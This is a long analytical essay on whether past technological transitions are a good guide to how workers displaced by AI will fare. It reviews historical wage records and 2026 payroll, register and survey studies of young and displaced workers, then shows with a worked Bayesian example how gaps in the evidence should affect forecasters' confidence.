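The choice of when to stop matters even more when the story lasts for generations. Suppose a weaver earns £20 a year until a machine cuts his income to £12 for the last twenty years of his working life. His daughter then earns £22 a year for thirty years, and her son earns £36 a year for fifty. The family's average yearly income compares with the original £20 as follows:

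| Years after the machine arrives | Average income | Compared with £20 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | £12 | −40% |
| 50 | £18 | −10% |
| 100 | £27 | +35% |

Every row is correct, but the weaver lost 40% in all of them. Over a century, his grandson's gains outweigh that loss. Measuring over a century is a sensible way to judge whether industrialisation was good for Britain, but a bad way to tell whether displaced workers recovered.

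Mokyr and colleagues acknowledge that, by many estimates, British wages took longer than an average working lifetime to catch up with productivity, and they write that nobody should trivialise what displaced workers suffered. The phrase "one-generation affair" sounds more comforting than it is, because a generation is about as long as a displaced adult has left to work. They also quote the American labour economist Ewan Clague, who predicted during the Depression that the "surplus of older workers will be eliminated by age and death", a process by which an economy can reach full employment without any older worker finding a job.

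Studying a long period can also make the past look worse. The Conversation counts two Communist revolutions, with a death toll approaching 100 million, as part of the aftermath of the Industrial Revolution. Longer periods include more events, good and bad, that had other causes. But a study that stops after five years may miss new industries, which take time to grow. The fairest period is the rest of their working lives for incumbent workers and a whole career for new entrants.

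### Do the precedents apply to AI?

One reason the past may be too gloomy a guide is that workers in most rich countries now have the vote, unemployment benefits and legal unions, none of which a British weaver had in 1820. Mokyr and colleagues note that governments did little for people displaced in the Industrial Revolution, and think the AI transition will need much more help, possibly including public money to top up low wages. With that help, losing a job would do less damage. Organised workers may also be able to slow the change. Schneider and Vipond report that when shipping containers threatened dockworkers' jobs, strong unions in some countries resisted layoffs for decades.

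These protections have limits. Benefits can replace part of a wage, but they do not create comparable jobs. Policymakers often turn to retraining instead, though Schneider and Vipond cite MIT researchers who favour it while acknowledging that it has had relatively little success. American women already had the vote when dial telephones displaced AT&T's operators, but the operators still ended up worse off. A union that prevents layoffs may shift the harm to young people by leaving employers with little capacity to hire them.

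Future jobs are also harder to imagine than the existing ones AI might take over. Nobody in 1820, for example, could have predicted telegraph operators. Mokyr and colleagues point out that Ricardo, one of the best economists of his time, was wrong about how machines would affect the overall demand for labour. Forecasts based on existing jobs will therefore tend to underestimate total employment.

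Those who argue that past transitions are too optimistic a guide to AI's effects point to the speed of change and the range of work that AI can do. Slow change gave English bootmakers time to retire. *Is This Time Different?*, from the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College, offers the reassurance that new technology still takes decades to spread fully. Schneider and Vipond add that American factories kept using water power until the end of the nineteenth century.

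But the teller story also includes mobile banking, which spread much faster than ATMs. ATMs took 25 years to go from 31 per million Americans to 1,135, and banks had to buy and install every one. Mobile banking ran on phones that customers were already buying for other reasons. AI can reach people in the same way. Employers may still need years to reorganise their work around it, and Oks expects such delays to continue, but probably to be shorter than in the past.

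The more serious difference is the range of tasks that AI may take over. Displaced workers have usually recovered by moving to work that machines couldn't do, as young women moved into typing when telephone exchanges stopped hiring. Mokyr and colleagues note that the machines of the Industrial Revolution could not reason, read, compute or make snap decisions. As early as 2015, they found it "frighteningly plausible" that AI would make this time different. According to The Conversation, automation may now change the work of people whom the first Industrial Revolution barely affected, such as accountants, lawyers, truck drivers and construction workers. If AI also takes over the jobs that displaced workers would have moved to, they can't recover in the same way.

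Mokyr and colleagues still expect most people to have useful work because of comparative advantage, the principle that people gain from doing what they are *relatively* good at, even if a machine is better at everything. Suppose an AI system can draft 100 contracts or answer 200 customer calls in an hour, while a person can draft one contract or answer ten calls. The person should answer calls and leave the contracts to the machine.

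Under this principle, people will always have something useful to do, but the work may not pay a decent wage. The machine could answer the ten calls a person handles in an hour in three minutes. If an hour of machine time costs $20, an employer would pay the person no more than $1 an hour. If machine time were so scarce that it cost $600 an hour, the person's hour would be worth up to $30. The argument therefore depends heavily on how scarce and expensive AI is, which we can't learn from the history of looms and tractors.

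Schneider and Vipond draw a different lesson from the range of tasks, arguing that the first Industrial Revolution may be the only precedent on a large enough scale, since digital technology since about 1970 has mostly helped workers instead of replacing them. They point out that an economist in 1750 with excellent data on recent decades could not have predicted the next century. If they are right, the teller and tractor cases are of little use for forecasting AI's effects, and forecasters must rely mostly on one old and badly documented case.

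The arguments on the two sides apply to different versions of the smooth-adjustment claim, so they don't cancel out. Because of votes, unions and welfare states, forecasts based on the past may be too pessimistic about household incomes. But with faster adoption and a wider range of tasks, such forecasts are probably too optimistic about whether incumbents will find comparable work, and possibly about jobs for later cohorts. The usual choice of episodes adds to the optimism about incumbents, because it favours growing economies, accounts that end early and workers within one country. The record on total employment is much less distorted, and the main doubt is whether it still applies.

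## Gaps in today's data on displaced workers and AI

Forecasters who doubt that they can learn much about AI from the history of looms and bank tellers can study today's workers, using far better records. In many rich countries, employers report each worker's pay to the authorities every month or quarter. Researchers can follow people through these registers by identity number, which avoids errors from common names, changed surnames and faulty memory. When someone disappears from the Danish payroll register, other registers usually show whether that person died, emigrated or stopped earning.

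Studies of AI that use such records still disagree, partly because each one leaves out different people.

### What a lost job costs

Comparing a worker's pay before and after a layoff understates the loss, because pay would normally have risen in the meantime. Researchers therefore compare laid-off workers with similar workers who kept their jobs:

loss = change in pay of workers who kept their jobs − change in pay of displaced workers

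Suppose both groups earned $50,000 at first. Five years later, the displaced workers earn $42,000 and the others earn $55,000. The displaced workers' pay has fallen by $8,000, or 16%, but their loss relative to the other group is $13,000, or 26% of their original pay.

*Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) made studying mass layoffs the standard way to measure what displaced workers lose. It used Pennsylvania's earnings records for 1974 to 1986 and looked at people who had spent at least six years with an employer. It concentrated on those who left when the employer was cutting its workforce by 30% or more. An employer who dismisses one person may have picked the weakest performer, but that is less likely when a third of the staff go. Long-term losses averaged about 25% of former earnings a year. Pay had begun to slip about three years before the layoff,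 so a study that used pay in the final year before the layoff as its baseline would have found a smaller loss.

Even this sample left out some displaced workers, because staying in it required some earnings in Pennsylvania every year. That excluded people who never worked again and people who found a better job in another state. The comparison group included only workers who kept the same job throughout, which many people don't do even at healthy firms, so the comparison overstates how far displaced workers fell behind.

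Later studies found that the earnings loss depends heavily on when and where workers lose their jobs. Davis and von Wachter (2011) estimated losses over twenty years for American men with at least three years in the job, giving later years less weight. Men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their former earnings if unemployment was below 6% at the time, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%.

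Bertheau and colleagues (2023) applied the same method to seven European countries and found that earnings losses in Italy, Spain and Portugal were about three times those in Denmark and Sweden. This matters because much of the evidence on AI comes from the Nordic countries. Athey and colleagues (2024) found wide variation even within Sweden, where the worst-affected tenth of displaced workers lost half their earnings in the first year and the least-affected tenth lost 6%. Older workers in routine jobs were especially vulnerable.

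### When an occupation shrinks slowly

Technology often shrinks an occupation over decades without any mass layoff. In *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline*, Edin and colleagues (2023) identified occupations whose employment in the United States had fallen by more than a quarter since 1984. They then compared Swedes who worked in the matching occupations in 1985 with similar Swedes in other occupations. Those who started in the declining occupations earned only 2% to 5% less in total between 1986 and 2013.

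The average is small mainly because it includes everyone in the occupation, and most of them never lost a job suddenly. Suppose 10 of every 100 workers in a shrinking trade are laid off and lose 25% of their earnings, while the other 90 change jobs when it suits them and lose 1%. The average loss is 0.1 × 25 + 0.9 × 1, or 3.4%, which is within the Swedish range. Slow decline also gives people time to retrain, and it doesn't put hundreds of workers with the same skills on the local job market in the same month.

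The two kinds of study don't contradict each other, because the 25% figure describes people who have lost their jobs and the 3% figure describes everyone in an exposed occupation. A forecaster who confuses the two will greatly overstate or understate workers' losses. Even 2% to 5% of 28 years' earnings is about 7 to 17 months' pay. Workers who had been among the lowest paid in their occupation lost more, up to 8% to 11%.

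The Swedish study leaves out anyone who would have entered a declining occupation after 1985 and couldn't.

### Job losses that people forget

The United States has no register as complete as Sweden's, so much of what researchers know about displaced Americans comes from surveys. Every two years, government interviewers ask a large sample of adults whether they lost a job in the past three years because, for example, their plant closed or their employer abolished their position. Until 1994, they asked about the past five years.

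Evans and Leighton (1995) concluded in *Retrospective Bias in the Displaced Worker Surveys* that the surveys understate job loss because people forget old layoffs or decide they no longer count. Suppose 100 people lose their jobs each year, and interviewers hear about 95 of the losses from the past year, 80 from the year before and 65 from the year before that. They will record 240 of the 300 losses and miss a fifth. The surveys also collect details of only one lost job per person, so someone who lost two in three years looks like someone who lost one.

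People who forget a job loss when surveyed are probably the ones who found new work quickly. If so, recall surveys undercount job losses and make the typical loss look more painful than it was.

Asking about AI adds another difficulty, because respondents also have to know why they lost the job. The SmarterArticles blog post *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) examines a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers from the summer of 2026. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, 95% said they hadn't, and the rest were unsure. About 9% credited AI with a promotion or other advancement.

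With a sample of that size, sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere between about 2% and 4%. Mistaken answers matter more, because if only 1 respondent in 50 wrongly blamed AI for an ordinary layoff, two thirds of the reported losses would be false. Losses that AI did cause could also go unreported. For example, a customer-service agent whose employer moved her work to a chatbot six months after letting her go might never learn that AI was the cause.

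### Young workers in American payrolls

The most closely watched evidence on AI comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used ADP's records of 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, up to June 2026, and found no sign of widespread job losses. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less-exposed peers. The gap had been 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

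To decide which occupations are exposed, they used a score that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024:

exposure = share of tasks that a language model could halve the time for + 0.5 × share that also need extra software

An occupation with 40% of its tasks in the first group and 30% in the second scores 0.40 + 0.15, or 0.55. In Norwegian data, office cleaners score 0.03 and one large group of software developers scores 0.77. The score measures how much AI could speed up the work, so a high score could mean that AI will replace workers in that occupation or that it will make them more valuable.

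Brynjolfsson and his co-authors then split occupations into fifths by exposure to AI. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of young workers fell by 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by 10% in the other three. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, a relative decline of 19%.

This measure double-counts anyone who moves between the two groups. With 100 young people in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs, if five would-be programmers become electricians instead, the groups become 95 and 105, and the gap is 9.5% even though everyone has a job. In the ADP data, about 57 of every 100 young workers were in the more exposed occupations at the start. By June 2026, those occupations had about 6 fewer young workers and the others about 4 more, so the total fell by 2. Employment in the whole sample grew by 6%, so young people's employment fell by about 7.5%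 relative to the whole sample.

The people who fell behind were mostly entrants. Nearly everyone aged 22 to 25 in June 2026 had been under 22 when ChatGPT came out. Firms hired fewer young people for exposed jobs but did not let more of them go. Young workers became less likely to leave their employers, and the drop was at least as large in highly exposed jobs as in the least exposed ones. English bootmaking had also shrunk largely because fewer young people entered the trade.

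### Is AI the cause?

Interest rates are the obvious rival explanation, since they rose sharply in 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates made almost no difference. In their main sample, young people's employment grew by 17.9 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, and by 17.8 points less after the adjustment. Excluding technology firms didn't change the results much either. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, and occupations where people mostly use it as a helper did not show this pattern. A general slump in office work would not obviously produce that difference.

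Education is harder to dismiss as an explanation. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation roughly halved the gap, from 17.9 points to 9.1, and made the estimate so imprecise that it was only just statistically significant at the 10% level. Graduates may have had a separate problem, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Or AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect. Both may be true, and the data can't separate them.

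The timing also makes AI's effect hard to isolate. Exposed occupations did unusually well in the pandemic, when office staff could work from home. Relative to the least exposed occupations, they gained about 13 points by mid-2020 and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that fall could be a return to normal, and most of that drop came before ChatGPT's release. The other 17 points came later, as the decline continued for more than three years after the pandemic gains had disappeared. AI is a plausible cause of a good part of this decline, but how much is unknown. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors say they are describing a pattern, not estimating AI's effect.

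### Who is missing from the payrolls

The ADP sample includes only full-time employees of firms that were ADP clients continuously from January 2021. It has few firms with under ten staff, and about 30% of its records lack a job title, though the researchers could fill in some of these from the same worker's records for other months. The sample leaves out freelancers, firms that closed (including any that closed because their customers started using AI), and start-ups founded since 2021, which may have hired some of the young people whom older firms did not. Results were similar when the researchers let firms enter and leave the sample, but that version still excludes firms that never used ADP.

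A comparison with the American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau household survey, shows how much this might matter. In ADP's data, young people's employment grew by 13.2 points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024. In the household survey, the gap was only 2.2 points, with a margin of error that ran from 5.5 points less growth to 1.1 points more.

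| Sector, ages 22–25, 2022 to 2024 | Gap in ADP payrolls | Gap in household survey |
|---|---|---|
| All sectors | −13.2 points | −2.2 points |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 points | −21.3 points |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 points | +24.5 points |

The two sources agree closely on banks, law firms and software companies. Nearly all of the disagreement comes from schools, hospitals and government offices, where the household survey shows young people's employment growing much faster in exposed occupations. Some of the difference is an artefact of a 2024 change in how the Census Bureau weights the survey. Counting respondents without weights widens the overall gap to 4.7 points. But the difference is also what we would expect if young people who couldn't get office jobs in business took them in the public sector or health care. Neither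 source follows individuals between sectors, so nobody knows how many did this or whether they were content with the pay.

Brynjolfsson's group therefore warns against applying the 19% to the whole economy. The direction of the effect is better supported than its size. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research notes that other researchers have found similar falls in hiring of exposed young workers in the United States and Britain.

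### Denmark compares users with non-users

An exposure score shows where AI could affect work, but not which employers use it. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) worked with Statistics Denmark to survey workers directly. In late 2024, they invited 115,000 people in 11 exposed occupations, from accountants to teachers, and about 25,000 gave complete answers. The researchers linked these answers to monthly records of pay and hours.

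Workers who used chatbots earned more than similar workers who didn't, by about 9% where the employer encouraged chatbot use and 4% where it did not. But the chatbot users had already earned more before ChatGPT existed. After subtracting these earlier differences, the researchers found no effect on pay or hours, and they could rule out an average effect larger than 2% in either direction. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not cut total hours either.

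Early-career jobs also declined in several exposed occupations in Denmark, but no more steeply at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. The data are consistent with encouragement reducing the early-career share of staff at those workplaces by at most a third of a percentage point. Because about 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbots, that amounts to at most 0.14 points across all workplaces, compared with an actual fall of about 0.6 points. Humlum and Vestergaard call this effect small, but it could account for up to a quarter of the decline. The Danish figures therefore rule out chatbot adoption as the main cause but not as a contributing one.

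Comparing AI users with non-users also misses any harm that affects both groups. A translation agency that bans chatbots may lose orders because its clients now use them instead. An employer that has not adopted AI may stop hiring juniors because it expects to adopt it next year. Humlum and Vestergaard argue that such effects on non-users must be small, partly because 99.5% of non-users said that AI had not affected their earnings.

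That answer, however, comes from people who were still working in one of the 11 occupations in June 2024. A copywriter who had lost her job to a chatbot in 2023 and become a hotel receptionist could not have taken part. The researchers partly address this by following everyone who had worked at the surveyed workplaces before ChatGPT, including those who had since left, and these workers' hours did not fall either. This is the best evidence so far that AI had not displaced many incumbents. But it is an average across whole workplaces, which can hide large losses among a few workers. For example, average earnings would fall by 2% if 8 workers in 100 each lost a quarter of their pay and the other 92 lost nothing.

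The Danish records also stop in December 2024, and the gap for young workers kept widening after that in both the American and Swedish data.

### Sweden, Norway and Finland

*Same Storm, Different Boats* (Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues, 2026) used a register of every employee in Sweden, so there is no doubt about who is in the sample. It compared jobs more and less exposed to AI within the same employer. By the first half of 2025, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed quarter of occupations had fallen by 5.5% relative to other jobs. It had fallen by 4.9% for ages 26 to 30 and risen by 1.3% for people over 50.

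They also looked at 4.6 million Swedish job advertisements. The number of advertisements had fallen steeply, starting in April 2022, when Sweden's central bank began raising interest rates, seven months before ChatGPT appeared. Many commentators blamed AI for a similar fall in the United States. In Sweden, advertisements for occupations exposed to AI fell by about 12% relative to others after the rate rise, and by only another 6% after ChatGPT, which could be due to chance.

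The employment result also has weaknesses. In every age group, exposed and unexposed jobs already had different employment trends before ChatGPT, though for the youngest workers the earlier trend was the opposite of the later fall. Swedish law also tends to protect long-serving staff when employers cut jobs, which could produce a gap between young and old workers even if AI had no effect. Lodefalk and colleagues did not track where people went. Total employment stayed broadly stable, so many of the missing young workers may have had jobs elsewhere.

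In Norway, by contrast, Hernæs and Kostøl (2026), in *Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?*, followed all private-sector employees to February 2026 and found that employment since October 2022 had grown by 0.1% in the most exposed occupations and 0.3% in the least exposed. Employment among young software developers showed some sign of a decline. Across all exposed occupations, the estimate for young workers was close to zero but imprecise, so it doesn't rule out a fall like Sweden's. The youngest group covers ages 21 to 30, which could dilute an effect on new graduates, although the Swedish figures for people in their late twenties suggest this can't be the whole explanation. The register also leaves out the self-employed, so a designer who loses a salaried job and goes freelance drops out of the data, and a freelancer's loss of clients isn't recorded.

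Finnish researchers found no effect on young workers, even with the Swedish study's method. Studies of four neighbouring countries with excellent records have therefore found one clear decline, one decline that AI-adopting firms don't explain, and two effects near zero. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), a November review of this research, treats both the size of the effect and its cause as unresolved.

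### New graduates in the summer of 2026

If employers had stopped hiring young people for jobs exposed to AI, unemployment among new graduates should have risen. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, checked this with the monthly household survey used to calculate the official US unemployment rate. They looked at June, July and August 2026 because graduates' unemployment is highest in summer and AI use at work had become widespread by then.

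Fairlie and Wu found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in 2026 compared with earlier summers, with older graduates or with young people who had no degree. Including people who said they wanted a job but weren't counted as looking for one raised the unemployment rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate did not increase significantly in 2026 either.

This is evidence against reading the ADP gap as a sharp rise in the number of young people out of work. It is weaker evidence against the gap itself, because a graduate who wanted to be an analyst and now serves coffee counts as employed, as does one who took a good job in a hospital. Someone who stayed on for a master's degree may not be counted in the labor force. The survey sample is also small once researchers divide it by age and occupation, so a modest rise in unemployment could go unnoticed.

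The studies cover different people and dates, which accounts for some of their disagreement:

| Data | Latest month | Result for young workers in exposed jobs | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| American payrolls (ADP) | June 2026 | 19% below less exposed peers | New and very small firms, freelancers |
| Danish survey and registers | December 2024 | Decline, but no steeper where employers encouraged AI | Later effects, harm that reaches non-users too |
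| Swedish register | June 2025 | 5.5% decline within employers | Where the missing workers went |
| Norwegian register | February 2026 | Near zero, imprecise | Self-employed people, public sector |
| American household survey | August 2026 | No significant rise in graduates' unemployment | Quality of the jobs they found |

### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. US employers ordinarily lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people a month.

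The count depends on what companies choose to announce. A firm with falling sales may prefer to tell investors that AI has made it more efficient, while a firm that has replaced its support staff with AI may keep quiet to avoid bad publicity. Such figures are also unstable. In a separate count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 job cuts in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October, a drop of 97%. A few large announcements can dominate a month's total, and the reasons employers commonly give for layoffs change over time, so the count can fall sharply without any decline in what AI can do.

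Many people could lose work to AI without being counted in Goldman's total of announced layoffs. A company that freezes hiring or doesn't replace people who leave can cut jobs without announcing layoffs. Self-employed illustrators can lose work because their clients now generate their own pictures, and no employer reports the loss. If an American company cancels a contract with a call centre in Manila, the agents there lose their jobs, but the American company hasn't laid off any of its own staff. Goldman's model, which is meant to include some of these effects, put AI's net drag at about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June 2026, more than twice the monthly average of announced layoffs.

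If 3% of roughly 160 million American workers had lost a job to AI, as the YouGov survey suggests, that would be nearly 5 million people, over twenty times Goldman's total. The survey probably overstates the true figure, because workers, like their employers, can blame AI for job losses it didn't cause. Goldman's count probably understates it. Neither source shows where between the two the true figure lies.

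The official unemployment rate isn't enough to tell how displaced workers are faring. It was 4.0% in November 2026, which is low by historical standards and strong evidence that AI had not yet caused mass unemployment. But the American labour force has about 170 million people, so even if all of Goldman's 208,000 were still out of work, they would add only about 0.12 percentage points. Anyone who did an hour's paid work in the survey week also counts as employed. And the rate can stay low while jobs are hard to find, as long as employers aren't firing many people either. Payrolls shrank by 6,000 in November, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000. Davis and von Wachter found that layoffs cost workers less when unemployment is low, but relying on that finding may understate the losses in 2026, because low unemployment usually comes with plenty of hiring.

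Lichtenberg compares the layoffs with Goldman's estimate that data centres have lifted construction employment 319,000 above its normal trend, though he warns that the two figures aren't comparable. The comparison also means very little for displaced workers. A marketing writer in Chicago is unlikely to become an electrician on a building site in Louisiana, and the electrician's job ends when the building is finished.

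Evidence on what happens to people who lose their jobs is still thin. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that finding a new job is taking them about five weeks longer and that workers aged 35 and over are suffering most. This report and the ADP data, in which older workers in exposed jobs are doing fine, can both be right. Few experienced workers may be losing their jobs, while those who do have a harder time than a 25-year-old would, much as AT&T's older telephone operators did.

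Today's figures on total employment are good, and so far they support the first version of the smooth-adjustment claim. For entrants, the 19% gap probably makes the situation look worse than it is. Unemployment rates and layoff counts make it look better, because they leave out people taking worse jobs and hiring that never happened. The evidence on displaced incumbents tends to understate the harm, because workplace surveys miss people who have already left and occupation-wide averages dilute the losses of the few who were laid off. Hardly any of these sources measure what happens to households or towns.

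## How much the gaps should change a forecaster's confidence

Direct evidence on AI and jobs covers only about four years, so anyone forecasting employment in 2030 or 2050 still has to rely on earlier history. Forecasters use that history to set a base rate, estimate a number to put into a model, or draw an analogy. Errors in the historical record affect each kind of forecast differently.

### Base rates in expert surveys

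A base rate is what usually happened in comparable past cases. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) collected forecasts between October 2025 and February 2026 from 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 401 members of the public and 38 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

On average, the economists saw a 61% chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Even so, their median forecast was that labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, would fall only from 62.6% in 2025 to 61.0% in 2030 and 58.3% in 2050. The economists expected 59.2% in 2050 even if AI progressed slowly, so most of that fall would have causes other than AI, such as an ageing population.

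The economists relied heavily on the past in their written reasons. They cited the historical level of participation, and they expected modest economic growth partly because electricity, cars and personal computers had taken decades to raise productivity.

If AI progresses rapidly, the economists expect participation of 55.0% in 2050. Karger and colleagues attribute the 4.2-point gap between the forecasts for rapid and slow progress to AI, and estimate that it equals roughly 10 million workers. But the economists gave rapid progress an average chance of only 14%, which helps keep their overall forecast near the base rate. A separate panel answered some of the same questions in February and early March 2026. Its median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the median in the main survey, yet forecast slightly higher participation in 2050, at 60.0%.

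Surveys of experts have selection problems too. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and 147 (about 3%) finished. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited. Weighting the answers by experience and region made the forecasts of labor force participation somewhat more extreme, but it can't correct for views that made people more or less willing to answer.

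Labor force participation is measured by counting people, so the gaps in the historical record matter little for this base rate. But the base rate is relevant only to the claim that total employment recovers. The economists forecast that unemployment among people aged 20 to 24 will rise from 7.9% to a little over 9% by 2030. This is closer to what people entering the workforce may face, but it doesn't show what happens to established workers who lose their jobs.

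In early December 2026, the median forecasts on Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, a site that combines many people's predictions, put the change in US employment at +1% by 2027, −0.5% by 2030 and −4% by 2035. One forecaster there argued that jobs may disappear surprisingly slowly, citing photo-processing workers, whose numbers took five years to halve after their technology was obsolete. Halving in five years means a fall of 13% a year, about five times the 2.5% that retirement alone could explain in English bootmaking, and is very fast for a photo-lab worker aged 45, even if it may be slow for an economy.

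Over a single year, the recent past is usually a good guide and experts barely disagree. In mid-2026, Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) published a panel's forecast that US unemployment would be about 4.4% from the end of the year until mid-2027. The panel has more than 100 economists and labour market analysts, according to Pulsenomics' *Labor Market Outlook Survey*. The most optimistic quarter of the panel expected unemployment to ease towards 4% by mid-2027, and the most pessimistic quarter expected about 4.7%. The rate was already 4.0% in November 2026, so the narrow range reflected the panel's agreement more than its accuracy.

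### A historical response inside a model

Goldman Sachs economists assume that AI will raise labour productivity by 15%, then apply what they call "the historical relationship between technologically driven productivity gains and job loss", as Fortune (2026) reports. On that basis, they expect AI to displace 6% to 7% of jobs while firms adopt it, and to raise unemployment by about 0.6 percentage points, or 1 million people, at the peak.

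A simplified calculation, which is not Goldman's own model, shows how so many lost jobs can produce such a small rise:

rise in unemployment ≈ share of workers displaced each year × years each spends looking for work

According to AEI, an American think tank, Goldman's central case spreads AI adoption over roughly ten years. If 6.5% of workers lose their jobs over that time, an average of 0.65% lose them each year. A 0.6-point rise in the unemployment rate then means that each displaced worker searches for about 11 months. If the search took two years, the rise would be 1.3 points.

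A gap in the historical data would directly distort such a model's forecast. If the data missed a fifth of past job losses, the true number would be 25% higher than recorded, and Goldman's 6.5% would become about 8%. But if the missing workers had found new jobs quickly, the same data would overstate how long displaced workers spend searching, which would offset part of the error in the unemployment forecast.

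Goldman allows that the past may be a poor guide to the size of the shock. AEI reports that the peak rise in unemployment doubles to about 1.2 percentage points if firms adopt AI faster or if it displaces more labour than past technologies did. In a combined downside case, the rise reaches about 2.4 points, or 4 million people. Even then, Goldman assumes that the displaced workers eventually find jobs.

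Joseph Briggs defended that assumption on a Goldman Sachs podcast. Even using a higher forecast of 9% of workers displaced, he expected unemployment to rise by less than one percentage point in any year. His main reason for expecting new jobs to absorb these workers was the "long historical record" of technology creating jobs. Like Bank of America's figure on new kinds of job, that record doesn't show who filled the new jobs. Because people who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed, a forecast of the unemployment rate could be correct and still miss workers who never recovered.

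### Analogies and Carnegie's three views

Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, compared AI with the Industrial Revolution in a radio interview in December 2025. He thought the Industrial Revolution "didn't cause mass unemployment" but did displace people (The Independent, *Bank of England governor delivers warning over AI’s impact on jobs*). In a speech the following May, Bailey (2026) said AI was probably the next general-purpose technology and warned that past experience suggests slow gains and uncertain effects on jobs.

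Bailey is more careful than most people who use this analogy, because he separates total employment from what happens to displaced workers. But an analogy doesn't provide a number, so his listeners can't tell how much it should change their confidence.

*The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a review for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, sorts forecasters into the alarmed, the patient and the excited. The alarmed, such as Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, expect AI to replace much white-collar work within about a decade. Hand weaving is the historical case that supports their view. The patient, such as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, expect the change to take several decades. Their best precedent is electricity, because factories took more than forty years to reorganise around it. The excited, such as the investor Marc Andreessen, expect AI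 to create more jobs than it removes, as past technologies largely did.

All of this history can be true at once, because each case is evidence about a different question. The weavers' collapse bears on what happens to workers already in a trade, electrification on how fast change happens, and growing job totals on the whole economy. The camps disagree about AI partly because each generalises from the one question its own precedent addresses to the others.

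Some precedents are also weaker evidence than they seem. Tawil cites a study in which Finnish firms that adopted automation between 1994 and 2018 increased their employment by 23%. Those firms may have grown partly by taking customers from rivals, and the 23% figure would not include any jobs lost at those rivals.

Tawil notes that optimists often rely on analogies because nobody can list the jobs of the future, and that this doesn't make them wrong. But it makes their case depend more on the quality of the historical record. He quotes Andreessen's claim that "technology doesn't destroy jobs and never will". The record is far from excellent, and even an excellent one could not justify "never".

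### The updating rule

The rule for changing one's confidence in the light of new evidence is

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

Odds are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a 75% chance is odds of 3 to 1. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

The percentages in this example are made up for illustration. A forecaster wants to know whether workers adjusted smoothly in some past transition and starts at even odds, or 1 to 1. Suppose a reassuring record, such as a series of rising wages, appears after 60% of smooth transitions and 20% of rough ones. The likelihood ratio is 60/20, or 3, so one such record raises the odds to 3 to 1, a 75% probability. Five independent records multiply the odds by 3 five times, raising them to 243 to 1, a 99.6% probability.

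If the workers who fare worst tend to die early, emigrate or drop out of the wage data, more rough transitions will leave reassuring records. If 40% of rough transitions do, the likelihood ratio falls to 60/40, or 1.5. Five independent reassuring records would then raise even odds to about 7.6 to 1, a probability of 88%.

The five records may not be independent either. If five historians all rely on the same wage series, any error in it affects all of them. Their records then count as one, and the forecaster's confidence is only 60%.

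| Five reassuring records | Combined likelihood ratio | Confidence in smooth adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, and 20% of rough transitions leave such records | 243 | 99.6% |
| Independent, but 40% of rough transitions leave them | 7.6 | 88% |
| All from one wage series, and 40% of rough transitions leave them | 1.5 | 60% |

In this example, double counting inflates confidence more than the bias does. Five unbiased records from one series would justify only 75% confidence, while five biased but independent records would justify 88%. Real records are usually partly independent. Feinstein and Allen both used London wage rates that Elizabeth Gilboy had copied out, but they made different choices about prices. If the five records amount to two independent sources, each with a ratio of 1.5, the odds become 2.25 to 1, or 69%.

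The same record can also have a different likelihood ratio for each version of the smooth-adjustment claim. A census that shows more people in work than before is strong evidence that total employment recovered. But it would show about the same growth whether the old hand-loom weavers had found good jobs or gone hungry, so its ratio for the claim about incumbents is close to 1, and even ten such censuses would barely change the odds.

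### When protest makes the record too harsh

A forecaster who starts with petitions, strikes and riots can make the opposite mistake. Suppose a harsh record appears after 60% of rough transitions and 20% of smooth ones. Each harsh record then has a likelihood ratio of 20/60, or one third, for smooth adjustment. After five independent harsh records, the odds of smooth adjustment are 1 to 243, and confidence in it falls from 50% to 0.4%.

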